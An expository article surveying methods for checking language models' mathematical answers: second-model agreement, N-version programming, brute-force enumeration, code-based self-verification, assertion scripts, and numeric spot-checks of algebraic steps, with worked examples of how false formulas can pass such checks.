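*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the best case for using a second model. The paper examines questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 further samples. On science questions, these repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common in larger models, while errors that varied between samples became rarer. A detector based on how much the sampled answers varied did little better than chance, and often worse, at telling repeated errors from correct answers.

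But the errors mostly did not carry over to another model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same one on only 9.6%. This is lower than the 60% from Kim and colleagues partly because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, so they included some questions that the larger Llama model would have answered correctly. The questions were trivia and science, so the overlap on mathematics could differ.

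Research on programming allows a more direct comparison of ways to vary a solution. It builds on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority output is used. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement appeared. Groups of five programs achieved 24% of the predicted improvement when all came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two. Mixing languages mattered less (37% for a single language, 44% for a mixture), and mixing prompt styles hardly mattered (42% for a single style, 44% for a mixture).

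MathPrompter varies only the prompt and the notation, the two changes that helped least in this study. Asking a second model to write the Python function should make agreement between the function and the equation more informative, with little extra effort. The mixed groups were still far from independent, though, and overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size.

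Combining models can also give worse answers than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on mathematics.

These results are less damaging to an agreement check than to voting. A vote has to produce an answer to every question, while a check can leave the doubtful ones for something else. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) uses this flexibility to save money. A cheap model answers several times, partly in words and partly as programs, and if the answers don't agree well enough, the question goes to a more expensive model. (Later methods also let a model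 check its own answers and give more weight in a vote to those that pass.)

### Using a different method

Different models sometimes make the same mistake because they all take the same shortcut. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately implemented one specification and their programs failed together more often than chance would predict. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 test cases and were run on a million more. At least two programs failed on 429 of these, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

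One geometric error caused much of the overlap. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. A program with this error would give the wrong answer for a radius of 8. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, and any two programs with it would give the same wrong answer in such cases.

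Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. A group can easily outvote a fault that occurs in only one of its programs, even when a shared fault remains.

To catch the circle error, the second solution would have to work differently, for instance by trying the three circles that have one side of the triangle as their diameter before the circle through all three points. Padhi (2026) makes a similar point in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, after two months of working with Anthropic's Claude on problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Padhi does not treat agreement with a second construction as validation if both rest on the same assumptions. In one case, Claude had produced a chain of five steps, each checked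 only against the one before. Padhi then ran a twenty-line script that compared the chain's final result with seven values from outside it. All seven matched, which was much better evidence than the step-by-step checks.

For counting problems, a program can often get an independent value by listing every case of a small version. Suppose a question asks how many ways 10 people can split into 5 pairs. A model might calculate 10!/2⁵ = 113,400, which counts each arrangement once for every order of the pairs. Dividing by the 5! possible orders gives the correct answer, 945. An equation and a Python function could easily contain the same error. With 4 people, the faulty formula gives 4!/2² = 6, but listing the cases gives only three: AB and CD, AC and BD, AD and BC.

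Brute force works as a check because a slow program is often easier to write correctly than a clever one. In *ALGO* (2023), a model writes an exhaustive-search program for a programming problem, and a script compares its output with that of the fast solution on random inputs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two rows of cards can be made to match by rearranging the cards and assigning letters to wild cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could not solve this correctly for long rows. Its exhaustive search gave valid answers for up to 10 cards but quickly became too slow beyond that.

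The test cases have to be large enough to reveal the error. With only 2 people, both pairing formulas give 1. Padhi also describes a pattern that held for five consecutive values and failed at the sixth.

The brute-force program also depends on how the model read the question. If the model treats the pairs as numbered, so that AB as pair 1 and CD as pair 2 differs from the reverse, the program lists six pairings for 4 people. That count matches the faulty formula, so 113,400 passes the check.

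## A model that checks its own answers with code

MathPrompter uses a script to compare two solutions. A simpler method is to ask the model to solve the problem, write its own test of the answer, and try again if the test fails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification*. They used GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could write Python, run it, read the output and continue. That model is long out of date, but later systems follow much the same pattern.

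### The prompt and the loop

The prompt is a one-sentence instruction to solve the problem step by step with the code interpreter, and it ends with "please verify your answer using code interpreter". It contains no worked examples and doesn't specify what to test.

Verification can end in three ways. If the result is True, the model gives its answer. If it is False, the model writes a new solution and verifies that one. If the model finds no good way to test the answer, the result is Uncertain and the model gives the answer anyway. In practice, the model sometimes revised its solution after a False result and did not test it again, so the recorded result stayed False even though the answer had changed.

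GPT-4 Code Interpreter already did some checking without this prompt. In one problem, a bus comes every 20 minutes from 5:13 a.m., and the model must find how long Jerry waits if he reaches the stop at 8:35. Its code first returned −311 minutes, which the model rejected because a wait cannot be negative. The code then returned 331 twice, which the model rejected because the wait cannot exceed 20 minutes. Finally, it divided the 202 minutes since 5:13 by 20, subtracted the remainder of 2 from 20 and answered 18. This kind of check finds only impossible values, so an incorrect answer of 2 minutes, the time since the last bus, would have looked plausible.

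Substitution is a stricter test. Another problem asks for the x that solves 3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ. When the researchers allowed only one piece of code, the model ran a numerical solver that returned about 1.0018, and it answered 1.00. Putting 1 back into the equation gives 28 on the left and 10 on the right, but the model never did this. When it could run code repeatedly, the solver first returned 0. The model substituted 0, got 20 on one side and 1 on the other, and tried different starting values. This time the solver returned 2.0000000000004463. The model rounded this to 2 and found that both sides equal 100:

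```python
x = 2
print(3**(2*x) + 19 == 10**x)   # True
```

The rounding is necessary because the same line prints False for the solver's unrounded value. The substitution shows that 2 is a solution, but proving that it is the only one takes a short argument. For x ≤ 0, 10ˣ is no larger than 9ˣ, so the left side is always bigger. For x > 0, the difference 10ˣ − 9ˣ increases with x, so it equals 19 only at x = 2.

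### What the check added

On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4 Code Interpreter solved 69.69% of problems when it wasn't asked to verify its answers, 69.29% when Zhou and colleagues asked it to verify them in words, and 73.54% when they asked it to verify them with code. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the 0.40-point drop with verification in words could easily be chance, but the 3.85-point gain with code is too large for that.

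The paper's abstract reports a much bigger improvement, from 53.9% to 84.3%. The lower figure is the previous best result, from GPT-4 with another prompting method and no interpreter. With the interpreter, the model achieved more than half of the 30-point gain without being asked to verify its answers.

The gain from verification varied widely by subject:

| Subject | No verification (%) | In words (%) | With code (%) | Gain with code (points) |
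|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number theory | 77.2 | 79.9 | 85.6 | 8.4 |
| Counting and probability | 70.6 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 6.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 50.1 | 52.6 | 56.6 | 6.5 |
| Algebra | 83.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 3.3 |
| Precalculus | 51.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| Geometry | 53.4 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 0.6 |
| Prealgebra | 86.3 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 0.2 |

Checking in words lowered accuracy in four of the seven subjects, while checking with code raised it in all seven. One table in the paper lists the number theory gain as 7.6, but the two scores beside it differ by 8.4, and another table lists the gain as 8.4.

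### Letting the verdicts vote

Zhou and colleagues also used the verdicts to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Plain voting counts every solution equally, but in their version a solution counts for more if it passed its own check. The score of a candidate answer a is

Score(a) = w_T × T(a) + w_U × U(a) + w_F × F(a),

where T(a), U(a) and F(a) are the numbers of solutions that gave the answer a and ended in True, Uncertain and False. The weights normally satisfy w_T > w_U > w_F. If all three equal 1, the formula becomes plain voting.

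One problem in the paper is to find the sum of all positive integers r for which the least common multiple of r and 700 is 7000. The correct answer is 8000, because only 1000 and 7000 qualify. The paper shows three attempts, with the answers 8000 (True), 12,600 (Uncertain) and 18,720 (False). Suppose that ten attempts gave these answers in the proportions below, and that the weights are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False. The counts and weights are invented.

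| Answer | True | Uncertain | False | Plain votes | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12,600 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 8000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 18,720 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Plain voting picks 12,600, while weighted voting picks 8000.

Sampling 16 solutions per problem and taking a weighted vote raised accuracy on MATH by a further 10.78 points, from 73.54% to 84.32%. Zhou and colleagues report that weighted voting beat plain voting at every number of samples they tried, as long as True had the largest weight and False no more than Uncertain. Giving False twice the weight of the other two did worse than plain voting. The verdicts are therefore informative, but the paper's tables have no row for plain voting with 16 samples, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the verdicts. Sampling alone could explain a good part of it, since plain voting also raised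 PAL's score without any verification.

On average, 95.88% of the answers marked True were right (the precision), so about one in 24 was a false accept. A model is more likely both to solve an easy problem and to find a test for it, so True may partly reflect that the problem was easy. The precision figure therefore doesn't show that checking would raise a solver's accuracy from 74% to 96%. The reported differences imply a recall of about 79%, so around a fifth of the right answers with a True or False verdict were marked False. Some of these were probably corrected answers that the model never tested again, which is a reason to give False a small weight instead of none.

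### Which answers can go back into the question

When a question states a condition that the answer must meet, a solver can check the answer by substituting it back, as with the roots of an equation. A program can also divide a number to test its remainders, multiply factors to recover a polynomial, or differentiate an antiderivative to recover the original function.

Many questions ask for a quantity that depends on a whole set of values, such as their sum, and substitution doesn't show whether the model has missed any of them. In the problem with 700 and 7000, the model tested r = 1000 and r = 7000, and both passed. If it had found only 7000, that value would still have passed, and the model would have answered 7000 instead of 8000. Any r that qualifies must divide 7000, so a complete check would try every divisor of 7000. Questions that ask for the largest or smallest value, such as the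 competition problem about complex numbers, have the same difficulty.

Other answers can't be checked by substituting them into an equation. If a question asks for a probability, an area or the number of ways to seat some guests, the usual check is to solve it again by a different method.

The gains by subject roughly fit this pattern. In number theory, a program can often test a condition such as divisibility or try every candidate, and in counting problems it can list the cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain in geometry to the need to understand diagrams. Another likely reason is that geometry questions often ask for a length, an angle or an area, with no equation to substitute the answer into. Prealgebra had less room to improve because the model already solved 86.3% of those problems.

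### When the solver writes the test

The main objection to self-verification is that the model decides what to test, and it may have misunderstood the problem. Suppose it misreads the question about r as asking for the smallest r instead of the sum of all of them. It answers 1000, computes the least common multiple of 1000 and 700, gets 7000 and reports True. MathPrompter's equation and function can agree on a misreading in much the same way. In weighted voting, every solution with the same misreading would also give the wrong answer the full weight of a True.

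Zhou and colleagues print three attempts at a geometry problem that show how much depends on the choice of test. The problem asks for the angle at B, given the points A = (1, −11, 2), B = (3, −4, 1) and C = (−2, 1, −1). In the first attempt, the model took the vectors from B to A and from B to C. Their dot product is −27 and each has length √54, so the angle is 120°, which the model found correctly. To verify it, the model put 120° back into the same dot-product formula and recovered −27. This tests little more than whether the model calculated the inverse cosine correctly.

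In the second attempt, the model used the vector from A to B instead, which points the other way, and got 60°. It didn't test this answer, but the answer would also have passed the test from the first attempt, because the dot product is now 27, which equals 54 × cos 60°.

The third attempt also gave 60°, but this time the model checked it with a different method, the law of cosines, which uses the lengths of the triangle's sides. The check correctly returned False, because the squared side lengths are 54, 54 and 162, which makes the cosine −1/2 and the angle 120°. The model attributed the disagreement to the directions of the vectors, decided that its first calculation had been right, and kept 60°.

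### Scripts with assertions

Later systems took some of these decisions away from the model or made them more explicit. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had the model write its whole solution as one Python script using SymPy. They prompted it to declare symbols with suitable assumptions (such as "positive" or "integer"), explain each step in comments, substitute solutions into the original equations, and remove any that break the problem's conditions. The scripts express such tests as assertions. If a condition is false, the assertion stops the program with an error before it prints an answer. A version called SymCode+ sends the error message back to the model, which gets two or three attempts to repair the script, though it can also use these attempts to rewrite the test that failed.

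With OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, SymCode+ solved 80.0% of the olympiad problems from OlympiadBench and 65.0% of 60 problems from AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers. The best methods that reasoned in words solved 68.0% and 51.7%, respectively. But on a 500-problem subset of MATH, chain of thought did slightly better than SymCode+, solving 93.4% compared with 91.4%.

The checks account for less than half of the gain on AIME, and exact algebra seems to have mattered more. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues removed components cumulatively. Removing the repair loop lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 61.7%, or two problems out of 60. Removing the assertions as well lowered it to 58.5%, about two more problems. Differences this small could be chance. When they also replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python, accuracy fell to 48.3%, about six more problems.

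The sample script from Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues shows how an assertion can pass without testing the answer. The problem is to find the distance QT, given a triangle with sides AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8 and squares ABQR and BCST drawn on the outside of AB and BC. The script places A and B on a line, solves for the position of C, constructs Q and T, and correctly prints 2√10. Its two assertions confirm that C is 8 from A and 6 from B, but they don't check Q or T. If a wrong sign had put the second square on the inner side of BC, the script would have printed 8 and both assertions would still have passed. They acknowledge that weak assertions can let wrong answers through.

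They also classified GPT-5-nano's failures on AIME. When the model reasoned in words, 41.4% of the failures were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% were misread problems and 31.3% were incorrect uses of Python or SymPy. The SymCode percentages match 9 and 5 cases out of 16, which is too few for the exact shares to be reliable, but the direction of the change agrees with Chen and colleagues' count for financial questions.

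The checking code can also contain bugs. In one printed example, the script found the pairs (12, 18) and (18, 12) and was then meant to check that the numbers in each pair added up to 30. It summed the list of pairs instead, and Python stopped with an error. Without another attempt, the model would have lost the correct pairs.

### A filter for small models

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked whether very small models could check solutions reliably. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters got much worse at checking sums of three-digit numbers as the number of terms grew, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference.

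T1 therefore checks solutions in two stages. A small model writes 64 solutions to a problem. In the first stage, it turns each solution's reasoning into code, runs the code, and discards the solution if the result doesn't support it. In the second stage, a reward model, which is a language model trained to score solutions, rates the remaining ones. The system adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, counting discarded solutions as 0, and picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers trained the small models for both stages on the judgements of larger ones.

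With this filter and a step-by-step reward model, Llama-3.2-1B outperformed Llama-3.1-8B on the 500-problem subset of MATH, but the 1B model could choose from up to 64 answers per problem, while the 8B model gave only one. In a more informative comparison, a 1B verifier with the code filter did better than an 8B verifier without it, and writing the code added only about 14% to the text generated for verification.

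The filter mainly tests calculation. In the bakery problem, unless the model corrects its wrong sign while writing the code, the code repeats the mistake and returns 62, and the solution passes the first stage. The reward model then has to catch the mistake. Kang and colleagues found that the filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting and on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy fell in geometry and at the hardest of the five levels.

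False rejects, where the verifier rejects a right solution, may explain those losses. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts right ones with probability q and rejects wrong ones with probability p. If the verifier compares two solutions and chooses randomly when it rates them equally, the probability of picking a right one is (1 + p + q)/4. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting like this, raising p improves the choice for any number of solutions if q stays the same. But a filter that also discards right solutions lowers q. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of picking a right solution drops from 62.5% to 60%. The researchers list false rejects as a limitation because the second stage cannot recover a right solution that the first has discarded.

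### Stating what to compute before writing code

T1's first stage follows the solution it is testing. In *AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model instead works out what would make the answer correct, then requests the calculations it needs. Zou, Zhu and colleagues argue that a model that starts writing code too early has to deal with loop limits and numerical precision before it has settled what to test. Each request in their system contains a context, a mathematical object and the result to return. A separate model call translates the request into Python, and the result goes back to the verifying model.

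One of their examples is a word problem. A chocolate bar costs c dollars and a vanilla bar c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The request looks like this:

- **Context:** c is a symbol
- **Object:** c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6)
- **Return:** the simplified expression

SymPy returns c. Since this is not 0, the proposed answer is wrong, and the correct total is 9c + 6. A person can easily inspect how the request translates the problem, but the software can't check whether c + 2 is the right price for a vanilla bar.

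When a test fails, the system revises the answer. If the revision leaves the answer unchanged, the system revises the test instead. For example, if the first test only confirmed that the answer met the conditions, the system may add a search for smaller values. It stops when the answer passes or after three rounds.

Zou and colleagues tested seven model settings on 170 competition problems, starting each method from the same initial answers. Average accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points with AMTFV and by 4.7 points with ProgCo-Py, in which the model writes verification programs and receives Python's output. AMTFV corrected 18.4% of the wrong initial answers and made 2.8% of the right ones wrong, compared with 12.2% and 4.2% for ProgCo-Py. The two systems also differ in their tools and in whether they revise the test, so AMTFV's larger gain can't be credited to the request format alone.

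The strongest setting, DeepSeek-Flash with its reasoning mode switched on, had a baseline accuracy of 88.8%. AMTFV raised this to 89.4%, a gain of one problem. Four methods that had the model criticise its answers in words lowered accuracy to between 81.8% and 86.5%. Accuracy fell more than it did when GPT-4 Code Interpreter verified its answers in words, which suggests that unreliable criticism harms a strong model more.

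In one problem, the answer is the sum of the fractional parts of aⁿ/97 over all whole numbers a and n from 1 to 96, rounded to the nearest integer. The initial solution got 4608 by assuming that, for each n, the remainders of aⁿ after division by 97 add up to 1 + 2 + … + 96 = 4656. This assumption fails only for n = 32, 64 and 96. When n = 96, every remainder is 1, so they add up to only 96. ProgCo-Py accepted 4608 after trying to compute the fractions directly, which runs into the limits of floating-point arithmetic because the powers are so large. AMTFV requested the exact sum of the remainders, got 439,312, divided it by 97 and corrected the answer to 4529.

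In another case, a problem asked for the smallest value that met certain conditions. The initial answer, 155, met some of them, and ProgCo-Py left it unchanged. AMTFV prompted a search for smaller values, which led to the correct answer, 110.

These checks take a lot of computation and time. With DeepSeek-Flash, AMTFV needed about 21 model calls, 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and four minutes per problem. ProgCo-Py made about as many calls but used over a million tokens and took 20 minutes.

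### How often models check, and whether it helps

Newer models often check their work without being told to. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on symbolic puzzles and mathematics, and used a larger model to judge which habits appeared in each response. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of the problems, while the other two models solved 36.2% and 10.3%. Qwen3-8B verified intermediate results in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. The three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that checking made Qwen3-8B better.

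The researchers also inserted the word "check" when a model was about to finish reasoning and start on its code, to make it continue reasoning. They did this twice per problem. Qwen3-8B improved by one point or less on five of six types of task and got slightly worse at mathematics. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost between 1.7 and 4 points on five of the six.

Training models to check their work also gave mixed results. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite worked solutions to include more verification, backtracking and similar habits. They trained three models on the rewritten solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was higher than with the same training on the original solutions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (49.5% against 44.7%) and for a version of that model specialised in code (52.8% against 51.6%).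 It was lower for Qwen3-8B (65.6% against 74.0%), even though the trained model showed the intended habits. The researchers suspect that the rewritten solutions disrupted a way of reasoning that Qwen3-8B had already learned. They did help the model's base version, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, after the first stage of training.

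## Testing algebraic steps at sampled values

The methods described so far test an answer after the model finishes its solution. A numeric spot-check can also test individual equations in the working, without a second solution or the original question. In 2026, researchers at the Technion in Israel built a checker that does this while the model is still writing. The reliability of such a check depends on how often a false equation holds at the sampled values.

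### Why random values expose a false polynomial

Suppose a model expands a cube and writes (x + 1)³ = x³ + 3x² + 4x + 1. The coefficient of x should be 3. Subtracting the right side from the left gives −x, so the two sides agree only at x = 0. At x = 2, for example, they are 27 and 29. This program tests the claim at five random whole numbers from 0 to 99:

```python
import random
for _ in range(5):
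    x = random.randint(0, 99)
    print(x, (x + 1)**3 == x**3 + 3*x**2 + 4*x + 1)
```

Each line prints True with a probability of only 1/100.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which several computer scientists found independently around 1979, gives a similar bound for every polynomial, in any number of variables. If a polynomial of degree d is not identically zero and we choose each variable's value independently and uniformly at random from a finite set S, the polynomial equals zero at that point with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S.

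Testing an equation means applying the lemma to the difference between its two sides. A checker can bound the degree of this difference without computing the difference itself. Both sides of the example have degree 3, so their difference has degree at most 3. With 100 possible values, the chance of missing an error is therefore at most 3/100. The actual chance is lower because the difference, −x, has degree 1.

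With one variable, the lemma follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, a polynomial can have infinitely many zeros, so the proof removes one variable at a time. If xᵏ is the highest power of x in the polynomial, its coefficient is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k, so it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it does not vanish, a polynomial of degree k in x alone remains, and a random x is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. For the polynomial xy and the values 0 to 9, the bound is 2/10, and the polynomial is zero at 19 of the 100 possible pairs.

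The bounds for independent samples multiply, so five samples for the cubic claim would all miss an error with probability at most (3/100)⁵, or about one in 41 million. Sampling from a larger set also helps. A single sample from a million values would miss an error with probability at most three in a million. With one variable, checking a few fixed values can prove the claim. A nonzero polynomial of degree 3 or less cannot have four roots, so if two cubic expressions agree at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, they are equal for every x.

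### Functions that the lemma does not cover

The lemma applies only to polynomials. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so the false claim sin(πx) = 0 would pass a test at all 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99, although sin(πx) = 1 at x = 1/2.

A cautionary example from *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Majumdar and Trizac, 2019) shows why this condition matters. Straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, with the points placed so that no three lines cross at the same point inside it. For n = 1 to 5, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹, but six points give 31 regions instead of 32. The correct count is a polynomial in n of degree 4. Five agreements would have proved the formula if 2ⁿ⁻¹ were also a polynomial of degree 4 or less, but it is an exponential.

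Two different combinations of sines, exponentials and similar smooth functions usually agree only at isolated points, and a random real number is very unlikely to hit one. But a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the check has to accept values that nearly agree, and two different functions can stay extremely close over a long range. Functions with square roots or absolute values can also agree on half the number line and differ on the other. There is no general bound like d/|S| for these cases. The chance of a false accept depends on how much of the sampled range the two sides agree or nearly agree on, which is not known in advance.

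### Checking equations as the model writes

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes the Technion checker. The model's text arrives in small chunks, and after each one a script searches for newly completed equations. The script splits chains such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.

The script then discards equations that are probably not meant as identities. It drops any equation with a single symbol alone on one side, such as x = θ/A, because it treats these as definitions. It also drops very short claims and equations whose two sides contain different variables. This last rule removes many equations to be solved, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which hold only for particular values of x.

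These rules can exclude an identity or let through an equation that holds only for some values. The identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 has a variable on only one side, so the script would drop it. The condition 2x + 1 = x + 4 has x on both sides, so the script would pass it to the checker, where it would fail at every value except x = 3. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the filters can exclude equations worth checking.

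SymPy evaluates the remaining equations numerically. If an equation has no variables, the checker compares two numbers. Otherwise, it substitutes sampled values and compares the results within a tolerance. The procedure comes from *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), an earlier benchmark of university-level algebra and calculus by the same three researchers. *ASyMOB* gives every variable a random value, counts two results as equal if they differ by less than 0.002%, and repeats the comparison five times. Correct answers to an indefinite integral can differ by a constant, so for those questions it requires only that the difference be the same each time.

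The step checker returns one of four verdicts:

- **Holds:** the two sides agree at the sampled values.
- **Fails:** they disagree.
- **Not evaluable:** SymPy cannot calculate one of the sides.
- **Timeout:** the calculation takes too long.

Only "fails" interrupts the model. Elimelech and colleagues point out that "holds" means numerical agreement and not a proof.

Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on a CPU, while the model continues writing on a GPU. When a check fails, the system deletes whatever the model has written after the faulty equation, an average of 1.4 to 15.6 tokens depending on the model. It keeps the equation and adds a correction worded as if the model had noticed the error itself. The example begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two sides as −0.193147 and 0.140186, and ends with a promise to redo the step. (To six decimal places, these values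 are 1/2 − ln 2 and 5/6 − ln 2, so the error was probably in a fraction.) The model then continues from the correction.

The message does not contain the correct step, so the model has to find it. The system corrects the model at most three times per problem.

Fixed rules determine what to test, whereas in the self-verification methods the model selects the tests. The check therefore runs even when the model has high confidence in a wrong expansion. But the checker can only test equations that the model writes out, so it misses any step that the model omits or describes in words.

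### Results on 2,700 problems

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 2,700 easy to intermediate ASyMOB problems. Each model attempted every problem five times without the checker and five times with it.

| Model | Correct without checker (%) | Correct with checker (%) | Gain (points) | Answers interrupted (%) | Gain among flagged answers (points) |
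|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 5.6 | 53.1 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 3.0 | 41.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 1.4 | 21.8 | 6.0 |

The answers were 6–7% longer with the checker, mostly because the models reworked the steps that had failed.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also ran the checker on the finished answers from the runs without it and flagged those it would have interrupted. This let them compare flagged answers from both sets of runs. Accuracy on flagged answers was 6 to 10 points higher with the checker, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed. The checker helped Qwen3-30B most because it flagged more of that model's answers and the model recovered more often after a flag.

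The gain for Qwen3-4B is less certain. The paper gives uncertainties of ±0.5 and ±1.0 points for the model's two scores, and the number of problems the model solved on all five attempts rose only from 254 to 255. For Qwen3-30B, that number rose from 796 to 958.

The checker helped most on problems that the model solved only some of the time. Elimelech and colleagues grouped the problems by how often Qwen3-30B solved them in four attempts without the checker, then measured the effect on the remaining attempt. Problems solved one to three times out of four improved by 8.4 to 8.8 points and accounted for about 82% of the net gain. On these problems, the model can find a method that works but may make a mistake in carrying it out. The checker doesn't supply new methods, so it is less useful on problems that the model never solves.

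A flagged answer can still be right. The checker found a failed equation in between 22% and 72% of the wrong answers written without it, depending on the model. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, so at most 27% of all its answers were both wrong and flagged. The checker flagged at least 53% of the model's answers, so at least 26% were right and flagged, which is about two-fifths of its right answers. The model may have made a slip and corrected it later, the slip may not have affected the result, or the checker may have rejected a correct step. The published figures do not separate these cases.

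The experiment also had no third condition that inserted the same kind of message at random steps, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pointing to the right equation. A general reminder to check probably explains little of the gain, because when Payoungkhamdee and colleagues inserted the word "check" into other models' reasoning, it helped little and sometimes hurt.

### What the step checker misses

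Elimelech and colleagues note that the checker tests each equation without reference to the problem or the previous steps, so it cannot establish whether the solution answers the intended question, follows a sound strategy or starts from valid premises. They add that numerical sampling can miss errors, and that some steps go unchecked because of timeouts or because the script fails to extract the equation.

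The bakery solution would pass, for example, because 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 is correct arithmetic. The error in going from x² = 9 to x = 3 would also go unnoticed. The first equation has x on one side only, and the second looks like a definition, so neither would reach SymPy. Even if both did, checking each equation separately would not reveal the missing case x = −3.

Ignoring the context can also cause false rejects, a limitation the researchers list. Many ASyMOB problems state that their symbols are real and positive. A model may then correctly replace √(A²) with A, but a checker that samples A = −3 gets 3 on one side and −3 on the other. Similarly, when integrating, a solver may write x² + 2x + C = (x + 1)² + C, using C for "some constant" on both sides. The step is acceptable because the second C can absorb the extra 1, but if the program gives C the same value on both sides, the two sides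 differ by 1 at every sample.

When a step fails, the model may not be able to repair it. In the runs with corrections, 21% to 51% of the wrong answers in which the checker had found a failed equation became correct.

### How false formulas pass

The formula √(x²) = x is false for every negative x, because the square root sign denotes the non-negative root. A program that samples only positive values will accept the formula no matter how many values it tries. If the program instead picks five values uniformly at random between −10 and 10, the probability that all five are positive is 1/32, or about 3%.

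A smaller region of failure is harder to find. The formula √((x − 1)²) = x − 1 is false only for x below 1. If the program samples x uniformly between 0 and 10, each sample has a 90% chance of missing that region, and all five miss it 59% of the time. The program would need 29 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%.

The lemma is a reason to sample from a large set of values, but a percentage tolerance can hide an error when the values are large. The two sides of the false cubic formula differ by x, while each side grows like x³. The difference is about 0.75% of the left side at x = 10, and it is below 0.002% from x = 223 onwards, so the formula passes a check with a 0.002% tolerance at all those values. If a program draws whole numbers from 0 to 999 and compares the sides exactly, only one of the 1,000 values, x = 0, gives a false accept. With the 0.002% tolerance, 778 values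 do, and five random samples will all pass about 28% of the time.

An equation without variables gives the checker only one comparison to make, and repeating it adds no new evidence. For example, a checker with a tolerance of 0.002% will always accept 355/113 as equal to π.

### Agreement to hundreds of digits

Some false formulas are so close to correct that checking them at ordinary precision doesn't reveal the error. The best-known examples are integrals named after David and Jonathan Borwein. Let sinc(x) stand for sin(x)/x, with sinc(0) = 1. The integral of sinc(x) over the whole number line is π, and it stays π when the function is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). *Integration by differentiation* (Jia, Tang and Kempf, 2016) gives the value of the next integral, which includes sinc(x/15), as about (1 − 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹)π.

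The eighth integral is therefore about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ less than π. A check with a tolerance of 0.002% would miss this gap, which is more than a million times smaller than the tolerance. Majumdar and Trizac report that when the discrepancy first appeared in a numerical calculation, it was attributed to a software bug.

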